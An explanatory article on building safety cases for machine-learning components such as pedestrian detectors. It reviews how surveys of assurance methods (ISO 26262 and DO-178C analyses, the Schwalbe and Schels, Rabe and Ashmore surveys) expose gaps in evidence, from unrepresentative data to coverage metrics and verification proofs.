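# Surveys of machine learning safety methods and the missing evidence they reveal in safety cases

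## Safety cases and why machine learning leaves them short of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military equipment, and a regulator or another reviewer decides whether the argument holds. More recently, engineers have tried to write them for systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data instead of from rules written by a programmer, but they lack adequate evidence for some of the claims. Since about 2018, researchers and regulators have surveyed the methods that might supply this evidence, partly to help engineers choose a method and partly to find where no method exists.

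The use of safety cases grew out of accidents. *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) names the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. These industries had safety standards, often prescriptive codes, and a designer could claim safety by satisfying them. According to Kelly, the industries lacked thorough and systematic thought about safety, and a way of communicating it to the regulator.

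The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats a common definition that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, object to those adjectives because a document can be a safety case and still be judged a bad one on review. Their looser usage is more convenient here because most safety cases for learned components have gaps.

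### A small example

Suppose a car has a camera behind its windscreen. A neural network marks the pedestrians in each image, and ordinary software applies the brakes if one of them is in the car's path. A neural network is a learned component made of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons. Training sets the weights, the numbers that connect them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The toy safety case below covers the whole braking system.

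The top claim of a safety case might read, "The braking system is acceptably safe on town streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h." The second half describes the operational domain, the conditions and inputs under which the system is meant to work. Nobody can test such a claim directly, so engineers break it into smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers know the hazards that matter | Records of the hazard analysis, accident statistics | The list omits no credible hazard |
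| If every part meets its requirements, those hazards are acceptably rare | Stopping-distance calculations, expert review | Tyres and road surface match the calculations |
| The network meets its requirements, such as placing each pedestrian to within 50 cm | Test results on labelled images | The test images resemble what the camera will meet |
| The braking software and the brakes respond correctly and in time | Code review, software tests, track trials | Garages maintain the brakes |

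Holloway and Graydon list five parts of a well-structured case, and this case has all five: claims, evidence, assumptions, context (the operational domain) and an argument for why the four sub-claims are enough to support the top one. An assumption is a statement the case relies on without arguing for it. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) take the 50 cm requirement as an example from earlier work on a pedestrian detector. Engineers had derived it from a requirement that the whole car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.

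Most of the problems are in the third row. Its assumption is about representativeness, which is how well a data set reflects the inputs the system will receive in its operational domain.

### Where the evidence comes from in ordinary software

For cars, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, sets the order of work. Engineers analyse the hazards, classify each hazardous event, set safety goals and derive safety requirements from those goals. They classify events by severity (how badly someone could be injured), exposure (how often people are in that situation) and controllability (whether a driver could still avert the harm). Missing a pedestrian scores high on severity, and braking for a pedestrian who is not there may also score high if a lorry is close behind. The list of hazardous events grows quickly. A writer in the trade magazine *Autonomous Vehicle International* counts up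 to 36 pre-crash scenarios for each representative stretch of road.

Development then follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down the left arm, turning safety goals into system requirements, then software requirements, then a design, and finally code. They work back up the right arm, testing single units against the design, the assembled software against the software requirements, and the whole car against the safety goals. They can therefore compare every test result with what they wrote at the same level on the left arm.

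Verification checks whether a component meets its stated requirements, while validation checks whether the requirements and test cases were the right ones. If the requirements describe only people on foot, a detector can pass every verification test and still miss a wheelchair user, and only validation could reveal the mistake. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out that machine learning engineers use "validation" differently, to mean the frequent checks by which a development team calibrates its training runs.

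Aircraft software has DO-178C, which defines five levels according to the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Higher levels carry more objectives, and two kinds of objective matter for what follows:

- Traceability. The developer links every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), this ensures that each line is there for a reason and that no requirement goes unaddressed.
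- Structural coverage. The developer measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C the tests must run every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds a showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome independently. Code that the tests never reach is a warning: either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

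DO-178C does not call for a safety case, but Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the one it implies. Its central step infers that the software is acceptably safe because it does what its requirements state. That inference is bad in general, but it works in aviation because a separate safety process is supposed to make sure that the requirements already contain everything safety needs. If the requirements are bad, a developer who follows DO-178C faithfully will produce software that correctly implements them.

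### What goes wrong with a learned component

The V model of development starts with a specification, but nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. That is a large part of why engineers use machine learning to detect pedestrians. The written requirement is only to "place each pedestrian to within 50 cm", and thousands of labelled images supply the rest. Ashmore and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the requirements. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, likewise describe the requirements and high-level design of autonomous driving as implicit in the training data.

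One response is to write requirements for the data. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) does this for a network that reads airport signs. It requires images from three named airports, in four kinds of weather, at four times of day and from distances of 10 to 16 metres, and it tags the image files so that a reviewer can trace each one to a requirement. This helps because anyone can now check that the foggy images are there. But the list covers only conditions that somebody thought of, and it has no category for a worn sign or a sign half hidden by a truck. The images also came from flight simulators, and even a complete list of conditions would not show whether simulated fog is enough like real fog. The inference from correctness to safety depends on complete requirements, and it is hard to see how anyone would show that requirements are complete when they consist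 partly of images.

Further down the V-model, reviewers would normally read the code, but a trained network's code is short and reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on weights that may number in the millions. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, compared DO-178C with the way engineers build a network. They judged it practically impossible to trace particular weights to particular functions, and found that human reviewers cannot check a network for accuracy or consistency as they would check a design. They also considered treating the weights as a data file, since DO-178C allows for files, such as configuration tables, that change how software behaves without changing the code. The developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is impractical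 for a large network, though feasible for a small table.

Their own solution works at level D, the lowest level with any objectives, because the objectives for low-level requirements and source code do not apply there. A network can therefore comply without anyone having to inspect its internals.

Code coverage is weak evidence for a neural network because it is too easy to achieve. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that, for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. Any image goes through the same multiplications and additions, so there are hardly any branches to miss. The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, meaning that it pushed their output above a chosen threshold, and Pei and colleagues proposed this "neuron coverage" as a replacement. The threshold matters because, as *An Overview of Structural Coverage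 Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) explains, every test passes a value through almost every neuron, and behaviour changes with the size of the values. Running a neuron once or a few times may therefore reveal little about what it does.

The remaining kind of evidence is a system's record, which engineers often rely on. The Ministry of Defence guidance permits this if the contractor shows that the old data apply to the updated system. For ordinary braking software, the contractor can argue this from the code, because the inputs are speed and distance, which mean the same thing in a new city. For a neural network that processes images, every pixel is an input, and nobody can list in advance which changes matter. Pei and colleagues gave a steering network an image of a bend, and it correctly chose to steer left. When they gave it a slightly darker copy of the same image, it chose to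 steer right, into the guardrail. A million kilometres of safe driving in Spanish summer daylight is therefore weak evidence that a system will drive safely in Sweden in November.

Retraining raises the same problem even when the operating environment does not change, because new weights make a new component. The developer may not be the one who decides to retrain. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications now run on large language models owned by another company, which can update the model after the safety case is finished.

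Testing is still useful. A detector that finds 99 of 100 pedestrians in images it was not trained on deserves more trust than one that finds 80. But using those results to predict performance on the street requires an argument, and that argument can lack support at several points.

### Four ways in which evidence can be missing

McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, argue that something is evidence only for a particular claim and only given certain background beliefs. For example, a rock on the floor beyond a broken window suggests that a rock broke the window, unless the rock was already lying there. Similarly, a detector's test score supports the claim "this detector scored 95% on these images" almost by definition, but it supports "this car is safe" only given many more background beliefs.

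An evidence gap is a claim in a safety argument for which no adequate evidence exists. Such gaps can arise in four ways that call for different remedies.

1. No method exists. The case needs a claim to hold, and nobody knows how to establish it. Tracing each weight to a requirement was in this position when Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel wrote in 2022. More testing does not help; someone has to invent a method, or the engineers have to rebuild the argument so that it no longer needs the claim.

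2. A method exists but is untested. Suppose that researchers have proposed a monitor that raises an alarm when an image is unlike the training data, and have tried it only on handwritten digits. It may work on town streets. The safety case cannot use it until somebody runs the experiment, on data that resemble the operational domain.

3. The method is tested, but it measures a different property. Neuron coverage is a good example. Researchers validated such measures largely on adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered on purpose to fool a network. Several studies cited in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) then looked for a link between coverage and the number of mistakes on natural images, and found no significant correlation. An engineer who reports high coverage as evidence that the tests would expose a missed pedestrian has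 measured something, just not that.

4. The result is never tied to a hazard. Here the measurement may be sound and the property relevant, but no step connects it to harm. Salay and colleagues found this in an earlier safety case template for autonomous vehicles. One sample claim put the vehicle at no more than 89 crashes per million miles, another had its object detector correctly identifying traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, and the template left out the reasoning from the second to the first.

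The missing reasoning in that last case is harder to supply than it looks, because mistakes differ so much in their consequences. A detector that misses a distant car for one frame has probably done no harm, but several misses in a row while the car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic can cause a collision. If two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians, but one misses people far down the road for a single frame at a time and the other misses children at the kerb for a full second, only the first is fit for use in a car.

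### What a structured survey adds

A long reading list won't reveal such gaps, because it includes only what people have written about. If nobody has published a method for some step of the argument, the list is a little shorter, and no reader will notice.

A structured survey starts from fixed categories. Ashmore and colleagues organise theirs by the stages every learned component passes through, from data collection to deployment, and give systematic coverage as the reason. Because these categories come from how engineers build the component, a category stays in the survey even when there is nothing to put in it. Some surveys also fix how they search for papers. In a systematic literature review, such as *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), the reviewers report their search terms, databases and selection rules, so that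 others can repeat the search and the reviewers' own preferences have less influence on the results.

An empty category in a survey may mean that no method exists, or that the search left out a term the relevant papers use. Full categories deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because the methods in forty papers on "testing" may all be untested on real systems, measure the wrong property or have no connection to any hazard. Counting papers exposes a missing method fairly reliably, but finding the other three kinds of gap requires reading the papers against a particular safety claim.

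## Surveys that sort methods by development phase

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, already lists methods for each step of the V-shaped process. How strongly it recommends each method depends on the function's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D marking the highest risk (the reverse of aviation's order). To find out what was missing for learned components, researchers could start by checking which of these methods still worked.

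### Which of the old methods still apply

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 concern single components and the rest concern the architecture. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside single components and connect these with ordinary code. They advised against using one large network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no stable parts for an assessor to examine, because retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure.

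They put each of the 34 techniques into one of three classes:

- Directly applicable. Most of these treat the component as a black box, for example by testing it with inputs at the edge of the permitted range. Fault injection also carries over, since an engineer can break links between neurons or change weights at random and watch the effect.
- Applicable after adaptation. A walk-through, in which a reviewer follows the code step by step, needs a new form for a network's weights.
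- Not applicable. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes means nothing for a neural network.

About 40% of the techniques fell into the last class, regardless of how strongly the standard recommended them. Many highly recommended techniques still applied unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the standard was less useful where the risk was greatest. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, the purpose of the rule about variable names is to help a human reader notice bugs.

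In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) asked two safety experts how to handle the seven techniques that are highly recommended for ASIL D and need adapting. Two interviews are limited evidence, but the answer on branch coverage, a form of structural coverage, is instructive. The paper's results table lists current tools as sufficient, but the discussion describes full branch coverage of a neural network as irrelevant and raises the question of how sensitive the network is to disturbances. Both can be true because tests of a neural network easily reach full code coverage, so a method that engineers can still carry out may no longer produce useful evidence.

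In a longer report, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, traced the losses to two causes: engineers lack a complete specification, and they cannot read the implementation. The report counts 83 methods, apparently because it adds eight coding guidelines to the earlier 75. For each cause, Salay and Czarnecki calculated the share of methods that remain usable at ASIL *a*:

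S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all methods *m* of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, so losing a highly recommended method affects the score more. The scores are then averaged over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
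|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and the report gives no score for that combination. But any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is missing. The share of methods left for such a detector is therefore at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

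Salay and Czarnecki's main remedy was the partial specification, a rule that every correct answer must obey even though it does not define a pedestrian. For example, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, and moving the contents of an image one pixel to the right must not change the classification. Such rules cover an unlimited number of images, which no training set can do. Engineers could use them to select data, guide training, check the trained network and check its outputs on the road. Each of these uses needs its own method, so engineers needed to know which methods existed.

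### The 2020 survey, phase by phase

*A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (2020), by Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels of the German car supplier Continental, starts from the same complaint, that the methods in ISO 26262 are not sufficient for machine learning. Its table sorts methods that could support a safety argument into four phases: requirements, development, verification and validation. Ashmore and colleagues instead organized their survey by the stages of producing a model.

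A column in the table lists the types of model each method works with, so an engineer who has already chosen a type of model can rule out the methods that do not fit. Many methods depend on how a model calculates its output. For example, a method that calculates gradients, meaning how much the output changes when a number inside the model changes slightly, works for a neural network but not for a decision tree.

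In the **requirements** phase, engineers write down what they will demand in place of a complete specification. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020), a companion paper for the same conference, suggests possible sources of rules, including physics ("pedestrians usually don't fly") and the meaning of words (children and adults are both pedestrians). A safety goal might require detection to work equally well whatever colour people wear. The survey also places runtime monitoring in this phase, as a requirement that something watch the network while the car drives. A monitor might raise an alarm when a pedestrian disappears for one frame and then returns.

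**Development.** Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that normally measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Engineers can build a rule into training by adding a penalty to the loss that grows whenever an output breaks the rule, for example when the network detects a child but no pedestrian. This works only for models that learn by reducing a loss, and a network that satisfies the rule on every training image may still break it on a new one.

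**Verification.** A solver treats the trained network as a long formula and searches for any input, within a defined set, that breaks a rule. It may find a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time. Methods that need less computation only estimate the range of each neuron's output. For example, if an input x lies between 0 and 1 and part of a network calculates max(0, x) − max(0, x), the answer is always 0. A method that tracks only ranges finds that each term lies between 0 and 1, so it can only place the answer between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot prove that the answer stays below 0.5.

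An exact method avoids this mistake by examining cases. Each neuron of this kind either passes its input on or outputs zero, so *n* neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The type of model also matters, because some solvers accept only certain activation functions, such as max(0, x) in this example.

During validation, engineers ask whether they set the right requirements and chose the right test data. Examining what the network has learned can help, because it may have learned something nobody thought to forbid. One simple technique is to cover part of an image with a grey patch, move the patch around and record how the network's confidence changes. If confidence in "pedestrian" drops sharply when the patch hides the zebra crossing but hardly changes when it hides the person, the network has learned to recognise crossings. This technique needs no access to the weights, so it works for almost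 any image classifier.

### From the table to the gaps

Schwalbe and Schels derived five open challenges from their overview: more powerful solvers, the inclusion of expert knowledge, validation that data are representative, validation that models are diverse, and model inspection with provable guarantees. None of these is a development phase without any methods. Comparing the methods with an argument that would use them helps show why the challenges count as gaps, and the companion paper contains such an argument.

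That argument takes the form of a tree. One of its goals is that the network has a low probability of systematic faults. Three goals support it: that the network performs safely on a representative test set, is robust, and uses the correct concepts and relations. Engineers have to attach evidence to each.

The argument for better solvers is that existing ones could check only some kinds of rules. Schwalbe and Schels wrote in the companion paper that the available approaches differed in performance, the activation functions they allowed and the rules they could handle. Methods that estimate ranges could check upper and lower limits on an output, while more general solvers could also check linear constraints. One of the paper's example rules is that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian, which is not a limit on an output and, because of the word "usually", is not broken by a single exception.

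The same rule shows why including expert knowledge is hard. A solver must be given "head" as a mathematical object, but the network receives pixels and may output only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Schwalbe and Schels observed that a formal language needs words and relations between them, "which are both seldom available for neural networks". Salay and Czarnecki had the same difficulty when they tried to define a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head, because it is hard to specify a leg in pixels. An expert may therefore know exactly what rule the network should follow but have no way to write it in a form that a machine can check.

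One whole branch of the tree depends on the training set being representative. Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that nothing guarantees this, and that even a representative set may contain too few dangerous cases because such cases are rare. A representative sample of town traffic would contain thousands of people waiting on pavements and perhaps no child running out from behind a van. Validation therefore has to show that the set matches ordinary traffic and that it contains enough of the situations in which a mistake would injure someone.

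Model diversity matters to engineers who want to use redundancy. Salay and colleagues had recommended running several pedestrian detectors, with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement as a sign of failure. If two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If they miss exactly the same people, the figure is 5%, and the second detector adds nothing. Detectors with different designs may still share mistakes, since a person in dark clothes at dusk may be hard for both to detect. Engineers can count shared mistakes on a test set, but the test set must be representative, so this gap partly depends on the previous one.

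Model inspection was a gap because the existing methods mostly produced pictures for people to interpret. In the companion paper, Schwalbe and Schels reported "a lack of quantitative methods" for analysing how a network represents expert knowledge, and they tried to supply one. They trained a network to sort German traffic signs into 15 classes with 98.2% accuracy. Then they looked for a representation of the digit 3 inside it, since a network that reads speed limits ought to recognise digits. They trained a small linear model on the network's intermediate outputs to mark where the 3 was. They scored the result as the overlap between the marked and true areas divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match would score 1.

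The best version scored 0.473 on average, but an otherwise identical version that skipped a preliminary step in training the small model scored 0.094. The network was the same in both cases, so the score depends heavily on how an engineer searches. A low score could mean that the network ignores the digit or that the search failed, and an assessor could not tell which. Such a score is far from a provable guarantee. Feifel (2025) has since sought safety evidence for pedestrian detectors by building interpretability into the networks.

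### How far to trust the list

In their abstract, Schwalbe and Schels promise to record the maturity of each approach and the types of model it suits. Their table has a column for model types but none for maturity, so readers have to collect the ratings from the surrounding text. This makes the table risky to use on its own. It can list a method tried on one small network beside one with years of use, and an engineer who copies both into a safety plan would not see the difference.

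The survey also excludes integration, the work of building a network into the rest of the car, so it lists runtime monitoring only as a requirement and offers no monitors to choose from. This omission is serious because Salay and colleagues had argued that, at high ASILs, better training data alone would probably never make the error rate low enough, and that the standard must therefore require fault tolerance. On that view, much of the safety case for a pedestrian detector has to depend on the parts of the car around the network.

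Schwalbe and Schels also report no search procedure, so they may have overlooked a method that is missing from their table. One person appears to have done most of the sorting. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a dissertation that includes the survey, Schwalbe (2022) reports having provided all the content, with Schels helping with style and focus.

The same dissertation develops methods for finding human concepts inside networks, and Schwalbe presents the review as revealing the need for them. Researchers ought to work on gaps they have found, but a repeatable search would have made it easier to believe that Schwalbe found the gap before proposing the solution.

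Schwalbe and Schels could reasonably reply that their stated aim was a top-down view leading towards a strategy for the safety argument, not completeness. For that purpose, a few good examples of each kind of method may be enough. The solver gap is still well supported without a complete survey, because anyone can check what the leading solvers accept. The diversity gap is less secure, because it amounts to a claim that nobody has published an adequate method, and only a documented search can properly support such a claim.

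### A repeatable search across the whole process

In *Development Methodologies for Safety Critical Machine Learning Applications in the Automotive Domain*, Rabe, Milz and Mäder (2021) sorted methods into four phases: specifying the operational domain, preparing data, training and checking the model, and integrating it into the vehicle. They published their search terms and took the first 40 results from each of four digital libraries, for 160 publications. They narrowed these to 87 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 44 by reading the full texts. They added eight more from the reference lists of those papers, for a total of 52.

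They also gauged maturity by recording whether each paper evaluated its proposal with numbers, only qualitatively or not at all.

| Phase | Papers | No evaluation | Qualitative | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Data | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model training and checking | 32 | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| Integration | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The rows add up to 60 because some papers contribute to more than one phase. Work on models is both more common and more mature than work on the other phases. It accounts for 32 entries, 23 of which have a quantitative evaluation, compared with seven of the other 28. Fifteen of the 32 concern building and training models, and 17 concern checking them. Rabe and colleagues concluded that the other phases needed more thorough research.

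Their numbers should be read with some caution. Because they took only the first 40 results, their counts depend partly on how each library ranked papers. The search terms include "verification" and "testing" but not "monitoring", which may have favoured work on checking models. The maturity test measures only whether an evaluation took place and what kind it was. A paper that reports a driving network's success rate in a simulator counts as quantitative, although that rate may be a poor guide to how the network performs on a real street. Only five publications used real-world implementations for their evaluation in driving scenarios, and the others with implementations used simulation.

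The two surveys agree that data is a weak point. Rabe and colleagues found model checking to be among the best-developed areas, while Schwalbe and Schels put two of their five gaps there, solvers and model inspection. I think both are right, because they measured different things. Researchers had published many evaluated methods for checking models, but those methods still could not establish the claims a safety argument needed. Funders who followed the count would put research money into data and integration, but a safety engineer at Continental would still have had no solver for the rule about heads.

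### Sorting by what can go wrong

A table sorted by phase tells an engineer when to use a method, but it does not show which weakness of the network the method addresses. Later in 2020, Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, organised an argument around four such weaknesses, which they called insufficiencies:

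- The network is a black box, so reviewers cannot follow its reasoning.
- It has simple performance problems, such as missing people in ordinary images.
- Its internal logic is wrong, as when it recognises a pedestrian by the crossing.
- It is unstable, so a slight change in the image changes the answer.

They derived safety requirements from these weaknesses, broke the requirements down and classified the kinds of evidence that could support them, using pedestrian detection as the example. They also argued that a safety case for a neural network needs diverse evidence, which makes sense given the gaps above. A test set can reveal missed pedestrians, but it may not reveal that the network relies on crossings to detect them if nearly every pedestrian in the set is standing on one. Inspection might reveal that reliance, but it cannot measure how often the car will miss someone.

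An argument that covers four weaknesses is only as good as that list. Three years later, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) listed twelve safety concerns. Some subdivide the original four, but others are hard to fit under them, such as a network that needs too much memory or power to run in the car.

The 2023 overview also covers two things the survey omitted. Schwalbe sorts methods by the concern they address, what they change and when engineers apply them, and now adds methods that work while the car is driving. These include redundant networks that vote, and monitors that check for unfamiliar images or for answers that contradict each other from one frame to the next. Instead of a maturity rating, Schwalbe sets three conditions that any method must meet before its results count as evidence: it must in theory measure what the argument needs, engineers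 must know that it works, and they must have applied it correctly.

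## A survey that rates methods against required properties

Schwalbe's first condition, that a method must measure what the argument needs, requires a list of those needs. Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of the University of York had already offered one in a preprint of May 2019. They listed 14 required properties, which they call desiderata, and marked which ones each method supports. A revised version appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021.

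### Four stages and 14 properties

The survey follows a learned component through four stages:

- **Data management.** Engineers collect samples, preprocess them (by resizing or labelling images, for example), add artificial samples where real ones are scarce, and analyse the result. They produce one data set for training and a separate one for verification, which an independent team can use.
- **Model learning.** They choose a type of model, set the options that control training, and train it. Sometimes they start from a model that somebody built for another task.
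- **Model verification.** They test the trained model on the verification set and may try to prove mathematically that it meets some of its requirements. If it fails, they go back to collect more data or train again.
- **Model deployment.** They build the model into the larger system, monitor it and update it. This stage takes in the integration work that Schwalbe and Schels excluded.

Each stage has three or four required properties.

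| Stage | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant | A set of German road signs is not relevant to a car for UK roads |
| | Complete | A set is incomplete if one kind of animal always appears against the same background |
| | Balanced | A set is unbalanced if nearly everyone in it is between 20 and 40 |
| | Accurate | Labels are inaccurate if they call cyclists pedestrians |
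| Model learning | Performant | A detector finds enough pedestrians without too many false alarms |
| | Robust | A model copes with a flooded road that its training data lacked |
| | Reusable | Parts of a face-recognition network help to spot a tired operator |
| | Interpretable | A decision tree helps to explain why a system handed control to a human |
| Model verification | Comprehensive | The tests cover night driving if the car will drive at night |
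| | Contextually relevant | The tests vary the weather, which means more to a driver than image contrast |
| | Comprehensible | The results show that a model misses white cars on forest roads |
| Model deployment | Fit-for-purpose | A detector that suits a slow shuttle may not suit a fast car |
| | Tolerable | The car stays safe when the network is occasionally wrong |
| | Adaptable | The maker can safely update the network while the car is parked |

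Complete and Balanced are easy to confuse. Engineers can check balance from the data set alone, for instance by counting the images with and without pedestrians, but to check completeness they must compare the set with the real world. A set with 5,000 images of each kind is balanced in this sense, but it can still be incomplete, for example if all the photographs were taken on a sunny day in July.

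Ashmore and colleagues derived the properties from the research they were surveying, whereas the stages come from how engineers build a component. A little-studied property would appear as a sparse column, but one that nobody had studied might have no column.

### Three rows of the data table

Each stage has a table with one row per method. Ticks on the left show the activities in which engineers typically use the method, or may use it. Stars on the right show the properties it helps with: a solid star means that the method supports the property, and a hollow star that it partly supports it. Three of the 18 rows in the data table look like this, with words in place of the symbols:

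| Method | Activities | Relevant | Complete | Balanced | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | Collection, augmentation | Full | Full | Partial | |
| Identify empty and single-class regions | Analysis, sometimes augmentation | | Full | Partial | |
| Use a generative adversarial network | Augmentation | | Full | Partial | |

For a pedestrian detector, experimental design means deciding in advance which combinations of light, weather and distance to photograph. Identifying empty regions means treating measured features of the images as coordinates and looking for large boxes that contain no samples. One such box might cover pedestrians more than 40 metres away in rain. A generative adversarial network, trained to produce artificial samples that resemble real ones, can add images where there are too few.

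None of these methods would catch a wrong label. Even if a plan calls for 500 images of cyclists in the rain, the people labelling them may mark half as pedestrians. The Accurate column is therefore blank in all three rows. Only four of the 18 methods in the table have a star in that column, compared with about two-thirds under Complete.

The four methods are adding artificial sensor errors to the data, confirming that the data-handling software works, documenting the process, and configuration management (controlling versions and changes). The last three are ordinary good practice in software engineering. None of the four directly checks whether a label is right, although the survey gives labelling errors as an example of what the Accurate property covers.

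### Four spaces of possible inputs

Complete has more stars than any other data property, but a data set can be complete in one sense and not in another. Ashmore and colleagues therefore define four sets of inputs:

1. The input domain, *I*, contains every input that the model can accept. Their example is a grey-scale image of 256 by 256 pixels, each with 256 possible shades. That allows 256⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different images, a number with about 158,000 digits, and nearly all of them would look like static.
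2. The operational domain, *O*, contains the inputs that the model may receive in its intended use. A fly on the camera lens belongs here, because flies are part of the environment.
3. The failure domain, *F*, contains the inputs that the model may receive when another part of the system has failed. A cracked lens belongs here.
4. The adversarial domain, *A*, contains the adversarial images and other inputs that the model may receive during an attack.

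*O*, *F* and *A* are all subsets of *I*, and Ashmore and colleagues add in the journal version that the spaces overlap. A fly and a crack may both appear as a dark smear across the network's input image. The difference matters to the engineers because they learn about flies by studying streets and about cracks by studying the car.

Engineers argue that the data cover *O* by breaking down the requirements and listing the situations the car will meet. For *F*, they check the car's design for failures that could change the image. Some of these failures will never reach the network, because the car can reject images from a camera that has failed its built-in test. For the others, engineers will probably need artificial images, since collecting thousands of photographs through broken lenses is expensive and sometimes dangerous. They then have to show that an artificial lens crack is similar enough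 to a real one.

In *A*, the attacker chooses the input, so the network is not protected just because that input is rare in ordinary traffic. Engineers can test the network against known attacks, but an attacker may use a new one.

A company could therefore record a million kilometres of ordinary driving and have a fairly good argument about *O*, but almost no images through cracked lenses and none from an attack. If its safety case claims only that "the training data are complete", a reviewer cannot tell which domain the company means. The case needs a separate claim for each domain, with its own evidence, but it need not claim that the data fill *I*, since no camera will ever produce most of those images. Statistics about *I* are still useful for finding large gaps in the data, and a system should detect when an input falls in the middle of one.

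### The 35 open challenges

Ashmore and colleagues end their discussion of each stage with a list of problems that need further research. Each problem has a code, such as DM04 for the fourth data management challenge.

| Stage | Methods | Open challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | 18 | 11 (DM01 to DM11) |
| Model learning | 13 | 10 (ML01 to ML10) |
| Model verification | 19 | 8 (MV01 to MV08) |
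| Model deployment | 12 | 6 (MD01 to MD06) |

The survey does not rank the challenges, because their importance depends on where the system will operate. For a pedestrian detector, though, some challenges clearly matter more than others, because large parts of the safety case depend on them.

**Completeness over the operational domain (DM04)** is an evidence gap of the type described earlier in which no method exists. Engineers can list situations and count how many appear in their data, but they cannot measure how much of the real domain the list covers. If the data include 900 of 1,000 listed situations, they cover 90% of the list but an unknown share of the domain, because nobody knows how many situations are missing from the list.

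*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates three problems that can look the same to a driver. Suppose a car built for Europe misreads a sign. The sign may be Chinese, and so outside the operational domain. It may be a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. Or the training images may have been adequate, but the engineers chose training settings that left the model unable to recognise the sign. The second problem is the only failure of completeness, and the only one for which more data is the obvious remedy. The distinction helps engineers diagnose a misread sign they have already found, but it does not give them a way to measure how many other signs the car would misread.

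**Coverage measures with no known benefit (MV02).** DO-178C sets a level of structural coverage at which aviation developers can stop adding tests. Ashmore and colleagues objected that nobody could set such a threshold for neuron coverage or for measures of data coverage, because nobody had shown the benefit of reaching a given level. For example, an engineer testing a car's software who raises coverage from 60% to 80% cannot tell an assessor how much safer the car is.

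**Proofs that do not map to real conditions (MV04).** A solver can prove that a network gives the same answer for every image in a small region around one image, such as all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 2 shades out of 256. Shifting the photograph one pixel to the left can produce an image far outside that region. At the edge of a white coat against a dark wall, a pixel may jump from shade 20 to shade 200, although a person would hardly notice any difference. Rain and dusk also change many pixels by more than 2 shades. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover most of the changes that a driver would call small. Ashmore and colleagues wanted a way to translate requirements about weather or lighting into properties that a solver can check.

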